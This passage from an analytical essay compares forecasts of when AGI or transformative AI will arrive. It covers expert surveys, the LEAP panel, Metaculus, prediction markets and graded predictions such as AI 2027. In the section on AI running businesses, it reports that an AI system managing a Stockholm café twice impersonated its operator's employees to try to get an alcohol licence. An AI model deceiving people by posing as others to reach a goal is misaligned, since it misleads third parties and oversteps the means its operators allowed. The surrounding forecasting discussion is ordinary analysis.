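The disagreement is also mostly about the distant future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation of labour by 2037, only ten years later. The two groups of respondents largely agreed that dramatic change could come soon. They differed in how they spread the remaining probability over the next century or two, about which nobody has much evidence.

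Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, argues for combining the answers on HLMI with those on full automation of labour. In a rough calculation, a log-normal curve (lopsided, with a long tail of late dates) through the 2023 dates for labour gives about an 18% chance of full automation by 2047. The chance of HLMI by then is 50%, so the average is 34%. The averaged curve reaches 50% in about 2070.

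Anyone who quotes only 2047 is therefore using the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. When Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, announced a preliminary HLMI date of 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), she called it biased to leave out the labour answers.

HLMI also doesn't match either route well. It doesn't require a single system, but it does require machines to outperform people at every task, so its forecast date is little help in estimating when a smaller set of abilities might be enough. The date is best read as an upper bound for both routes, since machines that do everything better than people can presumably make decisions better too.

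### The 2024 survey, and the usual complaints

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the researchers' median forecast was for AI to solve something like a Millennium problem in about 2054, a milestone that OpenAI's agents reached in the month the results came out.

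The 21-month delay is a serious weakness. Even if METR's time horizon doubles only every seven months, it doubles three times over that delay. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used 2047 as the most recent large-survey estimate for the arrival of HLMI, although respondents had answered before reasoning models existed.

Critics more often complain about who responds. Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and those who worry about advanced AI may have been more likely to answer than those who find the subject silly. Grace and colleagues took steps to limit this bias and found no sign of it in the answers to particular questions. That is some reassurance, but they could only compare people who answered the survey.

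Respondents also have little reason to be accurate, since nobody will check a forecast for 2116 in their lifetime. AI researchers are not necessarily good forecasters either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested this by asking for the chance of several events in the next few years. Of 157 experts, 41 called at least one event certain or impossible, which is rarely wise without inside information. But the study's main results hardly changed when Gruetzemacher and colleagues allowed for this.

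### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. For comparison, the institute asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events.

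LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks and 60 were economists, so more than half study AI's effects instead of building it. LEAP's median expert therefore has a rather different background from the median respondent to AI Impacts.

In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of these respondents, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The scale measures social transformation, which could come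 from either narrow capabilities or general intelligence.

The same 2026 round asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
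- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This is a forecast for the general-intelligence route, because one system has to be excellent in every office job. The milestone is easier to reach than HLMI because it excludes physical work, and the system can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and be expensive. A footnote to the same post gives another version, in which the system must beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so comparing the date with another requires checking which definition it refers to.

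The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, with 2050 as the median date if it does. Together, these estimates imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). People usually report the result as "AGI by 2050", which leaves out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
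| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, assuming a straight line between the last two rows. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

The question's wording also complicates the forecast. The institute asked when more than half of LEAP's panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, because there is no obvious authority to decide whether it does and a future vote can resolve the question.

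The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, describes how answers to an earlier LEAP question of this kind were misreported. The question was about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030.

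Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would vote "rapid" with 90% probability if it happened and 20% if it didn't. They should then give a "rapid" vote a 36% chance (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), not 23%. What share of the panel would vote "rapid" is a third question. titotal suspects that many panellists answered whichever version they thought they had read, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

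The institute corrected its report. Ezra Karger, its research director, defended questions of this kind, arguing that researchers can score them and reward accuracy, and that the panel as a whole is more trustworthy than any one member. Karger also pointed out that the error didn't affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted much of this but wanted the institute to ask for people's own beliefs as well, which seems clearly right and would require one extra question.

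For the AGI question, the distortion probably makes the forecast too cautious. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, but sees only an 85% chance that most panellists would recognise it if it did, and a 5% chance that they would declare it if it didn't. That expert should answer 81%. The forecast date may also be too late, since agreement tends to come after the event. People spent much of September 2026 arguing about whether AGI had arrived, and under LEAP's rule such a dispute counts as "no" until most of the panel is convinced.

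LEAP also asks about particular abilities, and these questions are more useful for forecasting the accumulation route. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round on AI that speeds up AI development. Other questions are about deployment, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

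Questions like these have clear answers within a few years, so the institute can find out who forecasts well. It is less clear how much that helps with forecasting AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks but still think AGI is decades away, if they believe benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades, disagree about whether they do. We can't tell which of them is right from how well they forecast benchmark results.

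### How much depends on who answers

In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues) found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

The second comparison partly reflects differences in jobs, since Anthropic's employees mostly work at computers and nurses and plumbers don't. The first comparison is about the same event for everyone, and the gap is still 52 percentage points. The staff see unreleased models and have a better idea of what is coming. But they also chose to work at an AI company and have a financial interest in its success, and we can't tell from the survey how much of their answers is knowledge rather than hope.

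Insiders haven't always given earlier dates than the public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which two groups of experts expected HLMI in 2061 and 2065, while readers of an article about a poker program expected it in 2039, more than 20 years earlier. By 2026 the order had reversed, both in LEAP and at Anthropic. Correcting every expert survey in the same direction would therefore be a mistake.

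### Metaculus, betting markets and Sentinel

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability curve for a question and revise it at any time. Users compete for points under written rules that say what would settle the question. For its main AGI question, a single system has to do four things:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person by exchanging text, images and audio.
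2. Assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, using suitable robotic hardware.
3. Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%.
4. Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to about five, even for questions that require robotics. Counting from 2025, that puts AGI around 2030, some 20 years before LEAP's median forecast.

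Part of the difference comes from the definitions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the Metaculus definition is too strict in one respect, since a system could do every remote job and still fail the robotics test, which involves building a model car. It also finds the definition too loose, because nothing in it tests whether a system can pursue a goal for weeks or have an original scientific idea. The question was meant to capture general intelligence and requires one system to pass every test, but there are so few tests that a broad, uneven model with a good robot arm could pass them all. In that case, the date would be a forecast for the accumulation route.

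Another part of the explanation is the users, who 80,000 Hours thinks are unusually interested in AI. It cites a 2022 tournament in which 33 superforecasters, using the same definition, gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. However, the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, when Metaculus's dates were also later. In Metaculus's favour, its users can update their forecasts within hours of new evidence, and their records on other questions are public.

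Written rules prevent arguments about what the question means, but someone still has to run the tests. An AI company has little reason to build a model car for Metaculus, so the question could stay open for years after a capable system exists. Metaculus users may also be forecasting slightly different things without realising it. In a comment on titotal's post, Yarrow Bouchard notes that Metaculus users expected a reliable general household robot only in mid-2032. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with AGI around 2030, though the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since housework is more varied than assembling one model kit.

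A prediction market combines traders' forecasts into a price. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens by the end of 2030 and trades at 40 cents, traders collectively give the event roughly a 40% chance. The prices of contracts for different years form a curve of probability over time, like the one from a survey respondent's answers. Betting real money gives traders a reason to be honest and to bet against forecasts they find implausible.

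That incentive weakens when the payoff is distant. Suppose a ten-year contract on AGI trades at 5 cents and a trader is sure that the event won't happen. Betting against it costs 95 cents and returns $1 in ten years, which is about 0.5% a year, less than a savings account usually pays. The trader has no reason to correct the price, so long-dated markets can overstate small chances indefinitely. Paying interest on the stakes would help, except with traders who expect AGI to bring either enormous wealth or catastrophe, because in both cases an extra dollar afterwards is worth very little to them. A market's rules determine whether it forecasts narrow capabilities or general intelligence. A contract that pays out when a company *announces* AGI forecasts whether the company will use that term, rather than what its systems can do.

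Small teams of forecasters can react faster than surveys and explain their reasons. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors large-scale risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Individuals also brought their forecasts forward that month. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

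These forecasts are for the general-intelligence route, or for something beyond it. "Superhuman AI" can mean several things, so Sentinel's three-year shift is more informative than either of its dates. But forecasters who read the same METR report and blogs in the same month are not independent, so when several of them change their forecasts together, it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent changes would be.

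## How the forecasts have fared and why they still differ

Forecasters who move their dates together can all be wrong, which is a reason to compare their predictions with what happened. It is too early to do this for forecasts of AGI for 2030 or 2050, but the dates of many short-range forecasts have passed.

### Benchmarks and mathematics

In October 2026 Todd scored a range of forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen within six to 18 months.

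| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
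| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters | Small so far | Small so far |

The largest miss was in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve something like a Millennium problem in about 2054, and Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked proof for one of these problems in September 2026. Two months earlier, Wiblin (2026) was a little surprised in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI hadn't accomplished more in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

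Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow an S-curve like the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, where steady progress adds a constant amount to the log-odds. If a score goes from 5% to 20% in a year, its log-odds rise from −2.94 to −1.39. The same rise the next year brings them to 0.17, a score of 54%, whereas a straight line predicts 35%. A year after that, the S-curve predicts 85% and the straight line 50%.

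Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40. By March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra raised the guess to over 100. METR's November figure was 27 hours, which would grow to about 35 by December 31 at the recent pace. That is within the January range and far below the March guess. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to harder tasks by November, while Cotra was forecasting results on the older kind. Still, the March guess may prove less accurate than the January forecast.

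Cotra also made qualitative forecasts in January, pairing an easier task (about an 80% chance by the end of the year) with a harder one (about 20%) in each of five fields. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) reports that by August AI had arguably already gotten a paper into a top mathematics journal, which Cotra had expected it not to do.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress in 2025. That could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The leading models passed eight hours by the following February, about six months later than in this fast scenario.

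### *AI 2027* compared with events

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it made numerical predictions for specific dates. Progress is measured as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so if something predicted to take 12 months takes 16, events are running at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project raised this to between 70% and 90%.

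Some of that increase may come from a change of method. The August grading dropped old predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, at least one of which had been much too high. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%.

AI revenue has been higher than *AI 2027* predicted. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The predictions about governments and the public were less accurate. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it has. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

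*AI 2027* described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, so progress at 75% of the scenario's pace does not mean their forecast failed. Few other forecasts from early 2025 came as close. By November, the speed-up from AI, as estimated from METR's figures, was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Agents, code and radiologists

Optimists have been much less accurate about work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 well-known predictions in September 2026. Five had reached their deadlines, and only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was right. The misses included Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code that year, and Elon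 Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions and has AI models check its verdicts, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often optimists are right.

Two of these misses look like errors of timing. According to Wiblin, by mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, though Anthropic has strong reasons to use its own model. Programmers in general began to find agents useful in December 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, had called them "slop" that October and thought they needed another decade, but he reversed his view within two months. *AI 2027* did better here than Altman or Karpathy. It predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to gain widespread use, while specialised coding agents began to change programming.

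Unlike the first three misses, the fourth was a conclusion about jobs drawn from a forecast of what AI could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training as radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Hinton's conclusion about jobs would have been wrong even if deep learning had outperformed radiologists exactly as he forecast.

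Revenue shows that businesses find AI worth paying for, but it measures use, so it does not contradict this record. Revenue forecasts are also no longer consistently too low. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

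### What the record means for the two routes

Fast progress on benchmarks is evidence that AI abilities are accumulating faster than most people expected, but much weaker evidence that they will be enough for autonomous decision-making. If uneven abilities were already sufficient for a lot of consequential work, rapid gains should have visibly affected employment and output by now. They haven't, which is roughly what someone who favours the general-intelligence route would predict. However, Narayanan and Kapoor would predict the same thing because institutions change slowly, so we can't infer from the absence of large effects whether AI systems lack the ability to do the work or the authority to do it.

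A few experiments have given AI the authority to run a business. Wiblin describes two by Andon Labs, which put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Mona, the café's AI system, hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and broadband, and ordered most of the supplies. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and twice impersonated Andon Labs employees to try to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent, and its AI system did almost no long-term strategic planning.

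Many new cafés run by people also fail, and there was no human-run café for comparison. Still, these systems had the authority and the everyday skills but lacked judgement about what mattered. This supports the general-intelligence route, at least for the models of early 2026.

The trend is more favourable to accumulation. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation that gives a model $500 and a vending machine, models' final balances rose over a year from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, and reaching $60,000 takes another 2.6, so at the same pace models would get there around April 2027. But the simulation is a game with an odd winning strategy, and some newer models score lower because developers have trained them not to use cutthroat tactics. Wiblin says AI running a business has gone "from catastrophic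 failure to mere failure", and that nobody can yet measure whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on clean work or falling further behind.

### Five questions behind the dates

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement about AGI to three issues: whether present methods can reach it, how quickly new capabilities will transform the economy, and how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level. (Language models did most of the drafting of their report, with people directing and checking.) Dividing the first issue in two and adding the choice of definition gives five questions:

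1. Which event does the date refer to?
2. Will present trends hold?
3. Which ability is the bottleneck?
4. Will better AI speed up AI research?
5. How quickly will people delegate authority?

Differences in definition explain a lot of the disagreement between forecasts, as the 69-year gap between the answers to two nearly identical survey questions shows, but they don't explain all of it. Experts also disagree when there is little room for misunderstanding the question, such as whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave this about an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

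People who expected AI progress to slow have mostly been wrong since 2022, but the next few years could differ. Wiblin points out that AI companies have been taking a growing share of the world's chips and memory from other uses, and that much less will be left to take by 2030. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. They also suggest that planners revise any long timeline once AI can complete multi-week software projects on its own. Arguably, AI has begun to do this. Cotra noted in March that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though only from very precise specifications.

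Even if trends hold, they may not lead to the ability that matters. Wiblin is most uncertain about how much training AI on work that a program can check will improve it at work that a program can't check. Cotra raises a related problem for the accumulation route. Even if a team of agents can do every piece of a six-month project, dividing the project so that nobody needs to see the whole might itself be a two-month task. In the most pessimistic view that Sarma and colleagues describe, present systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the design that would.

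If this last view is right, feedback would be limited too. Wiblin recounts an AI researcher's remark that some tasks that took a year of doctoral work a decade ago now take an afternoon, yet the field had advanced at a roughly constant rate because the problems got harder. The best evidence on the other side is METR's November assessment, which found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Four months earlier, Wiblin had concluded from two data points that the pace had returned to normal after Mythos Preview.

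Delegation will probably be the hardest question to settle in advance. People who expect rapid change argue that very capable systems will remove the obstacles to their own adoption, which today's systems can't do. If they are right, we can't predict later adoption from slow adoption now, and we won't have the evidence to settle the question until those systems exist.

The table gives simplified positions. A dash means that the forecast doesn't turn on that question.

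| Forecaster | Event and date | Will trends hold? | Main bottleneck | Will gains feed back? | Speed of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Yes, and speed up | Coding, then research taste | Strongly | — |
| Amodei | Nobel-level AI in several fields by 2027 or 2028 | Yes | — | Strongly | — |
| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research plausible in 2028, but perhaps not until the mid-2030s | Until about 2030 | Messy work | Unclear, because computing power may run short | — |
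| LeCun | Human-level AI in several years, possibly much longer | Not without a new design | Models of the physical world | — | — |
| Jones and Tonetti | Growth explosion, perhaps after 2100 | — | Tasks that stay with people | Weakly, until machines do nearly everything | — |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic transformation over decades | — | Reliability and institutional change | — | Slow, with people in control |
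| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual loss of human influence, no date | — | — | — | Fast, because of competition |

No two rows in the table cover exactly the same event, and several of the positions are compatible. For example, Kokotajlo could be right about AI research in 2027 while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals and banks. The last column has dashes because most people who publish early dates forecast only capability. Readers who want to know when machines will make consequential decisions have to estimate that themselves.

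Amodei's date comes from a January 2026 prediction of one to two years. If Todd's rule for company leaders also works over longer periods, which is doubtful, the wait would be one to six years, ending between 2027 and early 2032.

### Two forecasters with one model

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts show most clearly how much disagreement remains when forecasters use the same definition. In August 2026, their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 and January 2030, 26 months apart. They also used the same model and largely the same evidence, and both assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

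With Kokotajlo's central inputs, the simple extrapolation of coding uplift gives a wait of 21 months. The next table shows how much each input would have to change on its own to add 26 months.

| Input | Kokotajlo's estimate | Value that adds 26 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the uplift's excess over 1 | 5 months | 11 months |
| Uplift today | 2 | 1.03 |
| Uplift of an Automated Coder | 20 | About 700 |

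A threshold of 700 is absurd and an uplift of 1.03 is below METR's range, so only the doubling time could plausibly explain the whole gap by itself. However, several modest differences together could explain most of it. With an uplift of 1.6, a doubling time of seven months and a threshold of 30 (invented but not unreasonable values), the wait is 39 months, 18 months longer than Kokotajlo's. The longer doubling time, at least, is in the right direction, since Lifland and colleagues include Lifland among those who thought growth was slower.

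Different estimates of how fast time horizons are doubling explain only part of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. In April, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, and their median forecasts were about two years apart. Going from about one hour at 80% success to a work-year takes 11 doublings, so the half-month difference adds only five or six months. Requiring three work-years instead, as Kokotajlo had until shortly before, would add another seven months at Lifland's pace. The forecasts also depend on how much each doubling speeds up the next, and the AI Futures Project says that disagreement about this can lead to vastly different predictions.

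The rest of the gap comes from how each forecaster adjusted the model's date. Kokotajlo moved it only a month earlier. Lifland moved it later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland had also chosen a later date than the group's previous model, forecasting 2030 for a similar milestone when the model's date was December 2028. In August 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

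Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027. Most of the 26-month gap had closed, although no one had changed a definition. METR had published an estimate of a quantity that the two forecasters had previously guessed, and if that estimate is too high, both will now be wrong in the same direction.
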